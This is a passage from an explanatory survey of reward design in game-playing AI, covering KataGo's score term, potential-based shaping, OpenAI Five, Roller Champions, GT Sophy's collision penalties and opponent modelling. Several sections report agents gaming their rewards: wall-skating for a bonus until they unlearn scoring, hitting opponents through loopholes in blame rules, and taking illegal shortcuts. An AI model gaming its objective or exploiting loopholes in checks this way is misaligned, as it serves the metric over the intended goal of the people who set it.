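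The blind review that found suboptimal moves in nine of Leela Zero's 20 wins found them in only two of SAI's, which were played with λ = 1 and μ = 0. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points, against 6.3 for Leela Zero. But Leela Zero's sample came from 200 games, all of which it won, while SAI's came from the 194 it won out of 200. Leela Zero also won 359 of 400 games against SAI. Because the two programs used different networks, this result does not measure how pursuing points affects playing strength, but it does show that the program with fewer suboptimal moves in the endgame can be the weaker player.

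Evaluating a position as if it were level is risky when the agent is behind, because the agent may not take the gambles it needs to win. Using this adjustment only when the agent was ahead removed or limited the loss of strength. In some very bad positions, though, the adjustment seemed to help. Playing W3 with a two-stone handicap partly offset by komi, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of their games without the adjustment, and 12.0% and 22.5% with λ = 0.5. The third network showed no noticeable change, and results under lighter handicaps were inconsistent. The suggested reason for the improvement is that a program that overestimates its position keeps playing solidly until a weaker opponent makes a mistake.

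For SAI's matches against human players, Morandin and colleagues set λ and μ to 0 because their main aim was to win. SAI beat a professional in all three games, though it made some suboptimal moves. They also kept both settings at or near 0 for most of the training, since high values seemed to harm performance.

### KataGo: a win value plus a limited score term

KataGo, another Go program, adds the score to its objective directly. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives two reasons: to make the program more useful for analysing human games and to improve its play in handicap games. For a final margin of x points, the value is

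U(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, c is the weight on the score, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. Wu set c to 0.5 at the beginning of KataGo's main training run and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The network predicts the winner and the score separately, and the search maximises the expected sum of the two terms.

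The arctan function rises almost in a straight line near 0 and then levels off, so the score term stays between −c and +c. On a 19×19 board, a gain of 50 points over the expected margin is worth about 23 times as much as a gain of 1 point, rather than 50 times. With c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, the score term adds 0.015 to move A and 0.052 to move B, bringing their totals to about 0.92 and 0.25. Move A therefore scores higher under KataGo's objective, although B has the higher average margin.

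The formula also determines how much winning chance a point is worth. With c = 0.4, one point near the expected margin is worth about 0.013. The difference between a win and a loss is 2, so the point is worth as much as 0.7 percentage points of winning chance. That is enough to decide between two moves that both win, but it also means that KataGo should accept a slightly greater risk of losing to keep a point, even when the score term works as intended.

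Without x₀, the incentive to gain points would fade in one-sided games. At a lead of 40 points, another point would be worth less than a fifth of its value in a level game. KataGo resets x₀ before each search, so points keep their value when it is far ahead or far behind. This helps in handicap games, where the stronger player starts with little chance of winning, so a program that values only the result has little guidance.

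The same feature can discourage a necessary gamble. Suppose KataGo has a 2% chance of winning and finds a move that raises it to 4%. This adds 0.04 to the objective, about as much as 3 points of margin would. If the move lowers the expected margin by more than that, a quieter move has a higher objective value, even though it wins half as often.

Wu also changed the training games to suit these aims. In 5% of them, Black received up to three free moves, depending on board size, and most of these games had a komi that compensated White. KataGo played its training games to the end, with a shallower search once one side was clearly losing, whereas AlphaZero's could end in resignation. Wu notes that the score still provides something to learn from after the winner is clear.

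KataGo's largest network from this run was rated 76 Elo points above ELF, a strong Go program that also follows AlphaZero's design. A score term of this size is therefore compatible with superhuman play. The rating does not show whether the term made KataGo stronger or weaker, because KataGo differed from its rivals in many other ways.

### Ranking outcomes by order

Schmidt and colleagues describe KataGo's score curve as ad hoc and tuned by hand. Their alternative requires only an order of outcomes from worst to best. In Go, for example, every win could rank above every loss, with larger wins above smaller ones. After each training game, the player's reward is

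R = 2f − 1,

where f is the fraction of recent training games that ended worse for a player on the same side. This is called a cumulative-distribution reward, because f is the share of past outcomes that fall below the present one. As the agent improves, the recent games change and the rewards change with them. The network therefore predicts the outcome itself, such as a win in 11 moves, and the program converts the prediction into a reward using the latest games.

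The designer no longer has to choose an exchange rate between points and wins, but the method still produces one. Suppose that half of the recent games were losses and that f has the values in the second column of the table for the outcomes of moves A and B.

| Outcome | Recent games that were worse | Reward from order alone | Reward with a bonus for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by 20 | 10% | −0.80 | −0.65 |
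| Loss by 1 | 48% | −0.04 | −0.27 |
| Win by 1 | 50% | 0 | +0.25 |
| Win by 20 | 90% | +0.80 | +0.65 |

When the reward depends only on how a result ranks among recent games, A has an average reward of about 0 and B has 0.16, so the agent should choose B, as would an agent that maximises its margin. A win by 1 ranks above a loss by 1, but it adds very little reward because few recent games fall between them.

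The last column uses a version from Schmidt and colleagues that adds a bonus for winning. It compares the new game with every recent one. If one is a win and the other a loss, the win scores a full point. If both have the same result, the better outcome scores only α points, where α is less than 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in SAI's formula.) With α = 0.5, A averages 0.22 and B 0.13, so the agent should choose A. The bonus restores the priority of winning, but the designer again has to choose a number, α.

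In the game with two kings, the secondary aim was to win quickly and lose slowly. Schmidt and colleagues compared agents by having them play 18 games against a perfect player after each round of training. Agents rewarded only for the result never learned to resist as long as possible in lost positions. Agents with a hand-tuned reward for speed quickly reached perfect play, though the test favoured them because it used the same formula. The agent with the order-only reward played randomly at first, because it had no past games to compare, and then learned quickly. With the bonus for winning, the agent learned faster at first but was stuck for some time at an imperfect level.

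These experiments support the method for speed in a very small game, but they do not show how it would handle margins in Go, where one-sided games could be a difficulty. If a win by 20 points already beats 90% of recent outcomes, all larger wins fall within the top 10%, and the agent has little reason to extend its lead. Heavy losses have the same problem. Including handicap games in the training would add more one-sided results, but it would also change the reward for every ordinary result.

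## Extra rewards and penalties for conduct

Besides the score margin, designers add rewards and penalties for events during a game, such as capturing a piece or bumping into another car. Some of these terms speed up learning. An agent that starts with random moves may play thousands of games without winning, so a reward that comes only at the end gives it very little to learn from. Researchers call this use of intermediate rewards reward shaping. Other terms stand for conduct that the result leaves out, such as driving without hitting anyone. (The fault penalty in Orsula's air hockey did not go beyond the result, because faults also cost points in the contest itself.)

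Either an extra reward or an extra penalty can teach an agent to pursue something other than winning. Suppose a chess agent gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for every pawn's worth of material it gains and −0.1 for every pawn's worth it loses. A queen counts as nine pawns. If the agent sacrifices its queen to force checkmate, it earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it wins the opponent's queen and then draws, it earns 0.9, so it scores higher for the draw than for the win.

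### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential function Φ (phi), which gives every position a number. A move from position s to position s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. If γ = 1, waiting does not reduce the reward's value, and F is the rise in potential.

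For the chess agent, Φ could be 0.1 times its material lead during play and 0 once the game is over. Winning a queen still earns 0.9 immediately, but when the game ends, the potential returns to 0 and the agent loses the 0.9.

| | Sacrifices a queen and wins | Wins a queen and draws |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the result | +1 | 0 |
| Reward when the queen is lost or won | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| **Total with a plain material reward** | **0.1** | **0.9** |
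| Change in potential when the game ends | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| **Total with potential-based shaping** | **1** | **0** |

The terms cancel in the same way whatever happens in between. Over a game of three moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of each intermediate position appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The final position has a potential of 0, and the agent can't influence the starting position. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s₀), from every policy's total, so the best policy stays the best. Shaping still helps during training, because the agent receives the extra reward for winning a queen long before it has learned how an extra queen affects its chances.

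Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lacked this form. For example, if an agent is rewarded for approaching a goal but not penalized for moving away, it can step back and forth and collect the reward each time. With a potential, stepping back takes away the reward gained by stepping forward.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy look best, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number. In a particular game, however, such a change may be harmless. For instance, a bonus of 0.001 for a capture may be too small to alter any decision. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task.

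### Shaping with several players

These results apply to one agent in a fixed environment, but an opponent that is also learning keeps changing. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the guarantee to games with several learners, showing that potential-based shaping does not change the game's Nash equilibria. Because of the cancellation, as long as the other players keep to their policies, shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy a player could choose, so the player's best response does not change.

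Devlin and Kudenko also showed that, for agents that keep their estimates in a table, shaping is equivalent to starting the table with suitable values. A potential function is thus the designer's first guess at the value function, which the agent can correct through experience.

With several players the guarantee is limited, because a game can have many equilibria and the proof does not determine which one the agents will reach. Two teammates might do equally well whichever of them defends, but badly if both attack. Shaping can lead them to settle on one arrangement. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that it can improve a group's final performance as well as its learning speed. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* used it this way in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, with extra rewards for keeping a minimum distance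 from teammates and for taking on specific roles. Devlin and Kudenko also point out that the earlier proofs assumed a position's potential stays the same throughout learning, so those proofs did not cover cases where the designer changes Φ during learning.

### OpenAI Five: the enemy's reward and team spirit

Many successful agents use shaped rewards without any such guarantee. One is OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls a hero who collects gold and experience. OpenAI's paper *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a reward based on winning and on events such as gaining gold, losing a hero and destroying a building.

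OpenAI subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each player's own. Otherwise, both teams could do well by collecting gold in separate corners of the map. The subtraction makes the game zero-sum, but the objective still differs slightly from winning at Dota 2, because a team is rewarded for a lead in gold even if it goes on to lose.

The second adjustment spreads rewards within the team. If player i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the player receives

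rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄,

where τ (tau) is a weight that OpenAI called team spirit. Suppose one player earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 0.2. At τ = 0 the first player keeps the whole reward. At τ = 0.5 it receives 0.6 and each teammate 0.1, and at τ = 1 all five receive 0.2. The rule resembles the reward sharing that Willis and colleagues studied, confined to one side of a contest. OpenAI kept τ lower early in training, when a player has to find out which of its own actions earn rewards, and raised it later so that players would put the team first.

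### Roller Champions: the price of conceding

Ubisoft, a video game publisher, varied how much of the enemy's reward it subtracted from an agent's own. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents for a three-a-side sports game on an oval skating track. A team must carry the ball past a series of checkpoints before it can shoot at the goal. Further laps make the goal worth more points, but a team that loses the ball also loses its laps and checkpoints.

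The agents received a reward of 2 for each point scored and a small reward for each checkpoint, equal to 0.05 times the checkpoint's number. Everyone on a team received the same reward, as with team spirit at 1. Whenever one team received a reward, the other received a penalty equal to that reward times a "penalty multiplier". The multiplier changed the style of play considerably.

| Penalty multiplier | Behaviour that Iskander and colleagues observed | Chance of success needed to go for 3 points |
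|---|---|---|
| 1 (zero-sum) | Cautious and defensive, with no attempts at multi-point goals | 50% |
| ½ | Frequent attempts at multi-point goals and sophisticated defence | 43% |
| 0 | Quick to learn multi-point goals, slower to learn good defence | 33% |

The last column comes from a simplified calculation. A team can score 1 point for certain, for a reward of 2, or carry on and score 3 points with probability p, for a reward of 6. If it fails, the opponents score 1 point and the team loses 2m, where m is the multiplier. Carrying on is better if 6p − 2m(1 − p) is greater than 2, so p must exceed (1 + m) / (3 + m). With a heavier penalty for conceding, a risk must be more likely to succeed to be worth taking, much as it was with a low reward for scoring in air hockey.

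With no penalty, the two teams no longer have opposed interests and could both gain by letting each other score. Iskander and colleagues found that self-play helped prevent this kind of collaboration. In early versions, which let agents choose moves the game did not allow at that moment, training with penalties produced agents that did nothing. Blocking those moves solved this problem.

Iskander and colleagues also tried directly rewarding two habits, passing the ball and skating on the walls of the arena. The wall bonus went only to the player with the ball and rose with height to a maximum of 0.003. In training, the agents' total reward went up as intended, but they skated on the wall instead of playing the game and unlearned how to score. The passing reward failed in a similar way.

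The wall bonus can be worth more than a goal, even though it takes about 670 bonuses of 0.003 to match the reward of 2 for one point. The agent can collect the bonus immediately and again at every step, whereas a goal requires a long run of checkpoints. If each step of waiting takes 1% off a reward, an endless stream of wall bonuses is worth 0.003 / 0.01 = 0.3 today, while a one-point goal 200 steps away is worth 2 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.27. Scoring also ends the stream, because Ubisoft's training episodes stopped after one goal. A potential based on height would have avoided this problem, since the agent would have lost the bonus on coming down.

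After Iskander and colleagues removed the two bonuses, agents still skated on the walls to get away from opponents and passed to teammates waiting further along the track. Rewarding progress towards a win was enough to produce both habits, and agents used them when doing so helped.

Ubisoft intended some of its agents to replace players who had lost their connection, and for those it wanted a model that was "more fun than it is competitive". Iskander and colleagues used the penalty multiplier to obtain different levels of difficulty, and sometimes preferred an agent from the middle of training because it was less predictable than the strongest one. They also hid the score and the remaining time from the agents so that the same model would work in several game modes. As a result, an agent could not respond to a losing score by taking more risks.

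### GT Sophy: a racing reward without a reward for winning

Potential-based shaping can't make an agent play fairly, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If ramming another car is the best way to win, it remains the best way after shaping. A designer who wants fair play therefore has to change the objective.

Sony's racing agent Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is the best-documented attempt to shape an agent's conduct with extra rewards and penalties. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained on the Seaside, Maggiore and Sarthe tracks of the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Its reward was a weighted sum of up to eight terms, and the researchers tuned the weights by hand for each track.

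| Term | What it rewards or penalises |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the centre line; nothing while the car is off the course |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, with an equal loss when the opponent gains |
| Off-course penalty | Time off the course, multiplied by the square of the speed (by the speed itself on Sarthe) |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by the square of the speed |
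| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a direction other than the one they point in (not used on Sarthe) |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for contact with another car, whoever caused it |
| Rear-end penalty | Hitting a car in front, in proportion to the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for contact that the agent probably caused (Sarthe only) |

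None of these terms rewards the result of the race. GT Sophy acted ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.9896, so a reward one minute away counted for about 0.2% of its value. In a Sarthe race, which lasted more than 20 minutes, a reward for finishing first would hardly have affected its driving until near the end. The agent won by maximising rewards over the next few seconds for things that usually lead to winning.

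When rewarded only for progress, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent, since overtaking risked a crash. The passing bonus gave it a reason to overtake, and Wurman and colleagues found in tests that the bonus was important to the team's score. Because the bonus is the change in distance between two cars, an agent that passes and then drops back gains almost nothing. Wurman and colleagues made the bonus negative when the agent loses ground to rule out loops that it could repeat for reward, and this also encouraged the agent to defend its place. The bonus has almost the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the agent's lead over the opponent as the potential. But it covers only cars up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind and omits the discount, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not strictly apply.

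Short-range rewards can weaken an agent's strategy. GT Sophy took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the opponent enough room to pass it back. It also attacked cars that were about to serve a penalty, when it could have waited for them to slow down. The reward and the discount factor could plausibly explain this behavior, though Wurman and colleagues did not test that explanation.

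A penalty can also help an agent win. When Wurman and colleagues removed the off-course penalty, the agent left the track more often and its lap times got worse.

### Who caused the collision?

Sportsmanship was harder to quantify than speed. In competitive Gran Turismo, stewards review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. They tolerate light, accidental contact and consider context, including how the contact affected the other car's race. GT Sophy could detect contact but received no information about who was at fault.

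Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the alternatives the team tried. The first reward penalised every collision, including those that opponents caused. As a result, in tests against expert players, the agent sometimes braked or gave way when another car came near. To show the effect, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over to the side, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

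The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. It considered training a classifier to identify the driver at fault, but had too few labelled collisions. It therefore wrote rules by hand, based on the examples it had and on conversations with stewards. In each version it tried, the agent found a way to hit opponents without being penalised. A rule that blames only the car behind, for example, would let the car in front brake or cut across without penalty. Wurman and colleagues report that test drivers and stewards judged the agents much too aggressive while the team was trying to model blame more accurately.

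In an internal test just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, held in July 2021, the agents pushed cars out of the way and blocked overtaking moves too aggressively. The players who raced against them warned that officials would disqualify drivers who raced that way.

The solution combined the two approaches. A small penalty applied to any collision, whoever was at fault, which left the agent no loophole to exploit. Larger penalties applied to the clearest offences, which were rear-ending and, on Sarthe, unsporting collisions. Sarthe needed the extra penalty because cars go very fast there, and raising the penalty for all collisions made the agent timid.

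A penalty for any contact had made the early agents timid too, but Sony AI attributes the change to better driving and better training opponents. If a successful pass earns 1 point and a collision loses 5, attempting the pass is worthwhile only when the chance of a collision is below one in six, or about 17%. With the same reward, an agent that collides in 30% of its attempts should therefore give way, while one that collides in 5% should attempt the pass.

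The opponents in training affected conduct in a similar way. Sony AI trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced them against the finished GT Sophy. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions and had middling results, since they had seen too little variety. Those trained against aggressive cars learned that being near another car usually leads to a crash, so they kept away and were not competitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents had the fewest collisions and the best race results. Self-play alone did not solve the problem, because a human may brake a fraction of a second earlier than a copy of the agent would, and the agent behind then hits the car and is penalized.

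GT Sophy's team lost the July event by 70 points to 86. It received two collision infractions and a warning, while the human team received one infraction. GT Sophy's team won the October rematch by 104 to 52, but in the race on Sarthe, stewards still penalised GT Sophy twice for excessive contact and gave the humans one penalty and two warnings. In tests with parts of the collision penalty removed, the agent became notably more aggressive, and the drivers and stewards found it much too unsportsmanlike.

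People's judgement of good conduct shaped the agent partly through the penalties and partly through the choice of which policy to race. Training produced thousands of saved policies that differed slightly in speed and conduct. A committee compared their results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists and reported how they behaved. For the October race on Sarthe, Wurman and colleagues used two policies, a well-behaved one for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one for the rest.

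### Letting language models write the reward

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to replace most of this hand-tuning. They gave their system a one-sentence goal: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They then used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to turn that goal into a reward function for the newer game Gran Turismo 7.

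The system works in rounds. The language model receives the goal and a description of the data the game provides, and writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple terms. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements about good driving, and the system trains an agent with each. A second model, GPT-4.1, compares the five agents in pairs using driving data and video. One of the researchers watches the winning agent and writes comments, which the language model uses to revise the reward. After four rounds, the system trains a final agent for longer.

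Ma and colleagues ran this process and two simpler versions of it ten times each. To decide whether an agent drove fairly, they measured how long it was in contact with other cars and how long it spent off the course. They counted an agent as valid if neither time exceeded the longest recorded by any of five agents trained with GT Sophy's own reward. Each race lasted four laps, and the agent started last, behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers.

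| Version | Valid agents | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments mattered for conduct. Without them, seven of the ten final agents touched other cars or left the course for too long, although the best agent without comments was about as close to the race leader as GT Sophy. All the comments came from one person, so the study does not show how well the method would work with someone else's idea of sportsmanship.

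The two measures are also crude. Time in contact does not identify who caused a collision, so a car that several others hit from behind may fail, while one that spins an opponent with a brief, hard knock may pass. Aggressive blocking without contact does not count, although stewards and test drivers had objected to it in GT Sophy. Ma and colleagues added time off the course because some agents gained places through illegal shortcuts, which shows that a test of conduct can have loopholes just as a reward can. They acknowledge that agents meant for release are usually judged by people. Every GT Sophy agent passes by definition, because the limits are based on GT Sophy.

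The image model was a fairly good stand-in for those judges. It agreed with people familiar with the game 74% of the time, close to the 79% agreement among those people. Its agreement fell to 63% when it was given only the video, which was all the people had, so it relied heavily on the driving data. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier judgements to predict much better than chance and each run collected at most 40.

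The generated rewards scored much the same things as Sony's. All 200 that Ma and colleagues examined contained terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track, but only 15.5% had a bonus for crossing the finish line. The weights mattered at least as much as the choice of terms. For two unsuccessful runs, Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights until each reward matched the best run's almost perfectly. One of the retrained agents finished higher but also collided more than expected. Two rewards can give almost the same scores to recorded driving and still lead to different conduct, because training steers an agent toward the situations where the rewards differ.

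Meanwhile, Sony's own reward had changed. The version that Ma and colleagues used for comparison again includes a penalty meant to reflect fault, based on the difference in velocity, and keeps a fixed penalty for any collision.

### Sportsmanship rules in a planner

Another way to specify fair play is to write down the rule and penalize a planner for breaking it. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (Huang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated races between a defender in front and a faster attacker behind. It uses two rules from motor racing and defines each so that a program can check it.

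Both rules depend on blocking, which means the defender is ahead and the two cars overlap from side to side. Under the one-motion rule, the defender may move across to block only once. It breaks the rule if it is clear of the attacker's path, then blocks, then is clear again, then blocks again. Under the enough-space rule, the defender may not move into the attacker's path if the attacker is within a car's width of the track's edge and more than 1.5 metres per second faster.

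The planner looks six seconds ahead. Monte Carlo tree search chooses each car's intended position across the track, and a second stage computes the collision-free paths the cars would follow. Each driver's payoff is 1.1 times its own progress minus the other driver's progress. The defender's payoff also drops by 15 if it breaks a rule in force, and the attacker's drops slightly for erratic plans.

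In the main example, the attacker's top speed is 12 metres per second and the defender's is 10, so the attacker loses about 12 metres if it spends six seconds behind the defender. An illegal block raises the defender's payoff by at most about 12 but carries a penalty of 15, so the penalty works as a ban. If the penalty were 5, the defender would often do better by breaking the rule and taking the penalty.

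Huang and colleagues varied which driver knew about each rule. A driver that does not know a rule plans as if its penalty did not exist. They tested each rule separately, and the table gives averages over 50 starting positions on a straight. A positive lead means the attacker got past.

| Who knows the rule | Attacker's lead, one-motion rule | Violation rate | Attacker's lead, enough-space rule | Violation rate |
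|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2.10 m | 4% | −2.10 m | 16% |
| Both | +4.27 m | 0% | +1.46 m | 0% |
| Attacker only | −2.10 m | 94% | −2.10 m | 36% |
| Defender only | −2.10 m | 0% | −0.52 m | 0% |

The one-motion rule lets a defending driver block only once. When neither driver knows the rule, the attacker expects the defender to block every attempt to pass, so it stays behind despite being faster. When both know it, the attacker waits for the first block, then switches to the other side and passes.

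If only the attacker knows the rule, it makes the same switch, but the defender blocks a second time. The attacker ends up where it would have been without a rule, and the violation rate rises from 4% to 94%. The test is severe because Huang and colleagues fixed the attacker's strategy before letting the defender choose its best reply.

The one-motion rule also has no effect on the average result if only the defender knows about it. The defender would obey, but the attacker does not expect this, so it never makes the move that the rule protects. The enough-space rule helps an unsuspecting attacker a little, because the attacker can benefit just by staying in its lane near the edge. Results in a corner followed the same pattern. In these races, a penalty in the defender's objective let the attacker past only when the attacker's plan took the penalty into account.

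## Assuming a perfect opponent or modelling the actual one

Expectations about the opponent matter as much when the only aim is to win as they did in the races that Huang and colleagues simulated. "Maximise the chance of winning" determines a move only once the designer specifies the opponent. Minimax assumes an opponent who never makes a mistake, while AlphaGo's value network predicts the result of a game between two players of AlphaGo's own strength. An agent can also use a model of its actual opponent, which may help it win more often but leaves it worse off if the model is wrong.

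### What equilibrium play gives up

Always playing paper earns 0.25 a round more than equilibrium play against the earlier rock-paper-scissors player, who chooses rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. But it loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

Game theorists measure this danger as exploitability. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) defines it as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against the opponent best suited to beat it. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of 0, so equilibrium play has an exploitability of 0 and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1.

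An agent can also exploit its model partially, by playing paper with probability w and the equilibrium mix otherwise. On average, it then gains 0.25w against the modelled player and loses w against the worst opponent, one that always plays scissors. At w = 0.4, it gains 0.1 or loses 0.4. If the model is right with probability p and the opponent otherwise always plays scissors, the average gain is 0.25wp − w(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8, whatever the value of w.

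Many agents forgo the gain from modelling their actual opponent. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) point out in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* that programs approximating equilibrium play have beaten human experts at poker, Liar's Dice and Scotland Yard, but tend to win only slightly against weak opponents.

The usual way to model an opponent is to count how often they make each choice, but short records can mislead. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random will play rock at least 10 times in 20 rounds about 9% of the time. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) adds that counting choices this way assumes the opponent chooses independently in each round, and that a strong or deceptive opponent can exploit an agent that relies on the counts. Such an opponent could favour rock until the agent turns to paper, then play scissors.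 The paper therefore recommends staying with equilibrium play if an initial period reveals no clear weakness.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a compromise in 2007 called the restricted Nash response. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise chooses the best reply to the agent's policy. It then maximises its average payoff over both cases.

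*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes how to compute this response by building a larger game from two copies of the original. A chance event first selects which copy is played. In one, selected with probability p, the opponent's moves come from the model, while in the other the opponent plays freely. Only the opponent learns which copy was selected, so the agent needs a single policy that works for both. An equilibrium of the larger game contains that policy.

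For the player who favours rock, the calculation gives three answers.

| Assumed probability that the model is right | Agent's policy | Average against the modelled player | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The policy in the middle row is better than a simple blend of paper and equilibrium play. A blend with w = 2/3 also earns 0.17 against the modelled player, but its exploitability is 0.67, twice that of the middle-row policy. The restricted response never plays scissors, which loses to this opponent on average, and keeps some rock in case the opponent switches to scissors.

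The method guarantees that no other policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. If one did, it would also have a higher average over the two cases, and the calculation would have produced it instead. The designer sets the balance through p but learns the resulting exploitability only after the calculation. As the table shows, a small change in p can make exploitability jump.

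Johanson and colleagues tested the method in poker. According to *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014), the responses exploited opponents and still performed reasonably when the model was wrong. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) later compared responses to opponents who make mistakes but choose better moves more often than worse ones. In random zero-sum games, a restricted response to such an opponent was significantly less exploitable than the other model-based responses.

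In large games, a search has to stop before the end of the game, as Shannon's did. Milec and colleagues found that existing methods for robust responses failed when combined with such a search, and developed a version that works. It let an agent respond during play to opponents it had not seen before, and did better than earlier methods against the poker program SlumBot.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

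Restricted Nash response limits the loss from a wrong model, but the agent can still lose up to that limit in every round. In their work on safe exploitation, Ganzfried and Sandholm set a stricter objective for repeated zero-sum games. Over the whole match, the agent must earn at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. It may depart from equilibrium play only as long as the possible loss does not exceed what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

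In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, an agent that must not risk an expected payoff below 0 cannot exploit its opponent at all. Equilibrium play has an expected payoff of 0 even against someone who always plays rock, so the agent builds up no gains to risk, and any attempt to exploit the opponent's habit could bring its expected payoff below 0.

Now suppose that a player who throws too late loses the round. When the opponent is late, the agent gains 1 whatever it played, which gives it an allowance of 1 and lets it play paper in the next round. If the opponent then plays rock, the allowance rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, the allowance falls to 0 and the agent returns to equilibrium play, no worse off than when the match began. With an allowance of one third, the agent could play the mixture of rock and paper from the table. To keep luck out of the calculation, the agent credits itself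 with its mixture's average payoff against the opponent's move, not with the result of its own random choice.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the general rule, under which the agent adjusts a limit on exploitability during the match and plays the best response within that limit each round. The guarantee holds only on average, so the agent can still lose a match through bad luck. It also holds only in two-player zero-sum games. In games with more players, or with payoffs that do not add up to zero, even equilibrium play does not guarantee a fixed payoff. For those games, *Safe Equilibrium* proposes a strategy related to the restricted response, with a separate model of each opponent and a separate probability that the opponent follows it.

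Researchers are still working on how quickly an agent should come to rely on its model of the opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) ties the strength of a restricted response to the agent's confidence in its model and updates the policy between hands. Its safety certificate depends on an exact calculation over the whole game tree, so the method works only for games small enough to solve.

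### Why a perfect opponent is a poor assumption from behind

In chess, the stronger player can even up a game by giving odds, which means starting without a piece. A strong engine that starts a knight down loses against perfect play whatever it moves, so if it assumes a perfect opponent, it has little basis for choosing a move.

Suppose the engine can exchange queens or retreat and keep the position complicated. The numbers are its chances of winning.

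| | Against a perfect opponent | Against a human master |
|---|---|---|
| **Exchange queens** | 0% | 10% |
| **Retreat** | 0% | 40% |

Minimax gives both moves the same value. In practice an engine's estimates differ slightly, say 0.4% for the exchange and 0.2% for the retreat, so it chooses the exchange, which loses a little more slowly. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run a set of engines for odds games, raised the point in a forum discussion, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). He asked why giving up a rook should be better than moving the king when both lead to checkmate against perfect play. Answering that question requires an assumption about the opponent's mistakes.

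SAI's adjusted values helped two of three networks in handicap games of Go, but they do not solve this problem because they contain no information about which positions are hard for the opponent.

Some good ways of playing from behind work against any opponent, not only humans. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that the side with less material should always avoid even exchanges, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He was replying to a forum member who thought the engine's tricks worked well on people but probably less well on other engines. Kaufman expected the engine's advantage over ordinary engines to be smaller when the opponent was a traditional engine, but not to disappear.

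### Contempt and networks trained for odds

Chess programmers call an adjustment for a weaker opponent contempt. In its older form, it lowers the value of a draw. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design and usually called Leela, changes the prediction instead. (Leela Zero is a different program, which plays Go.)

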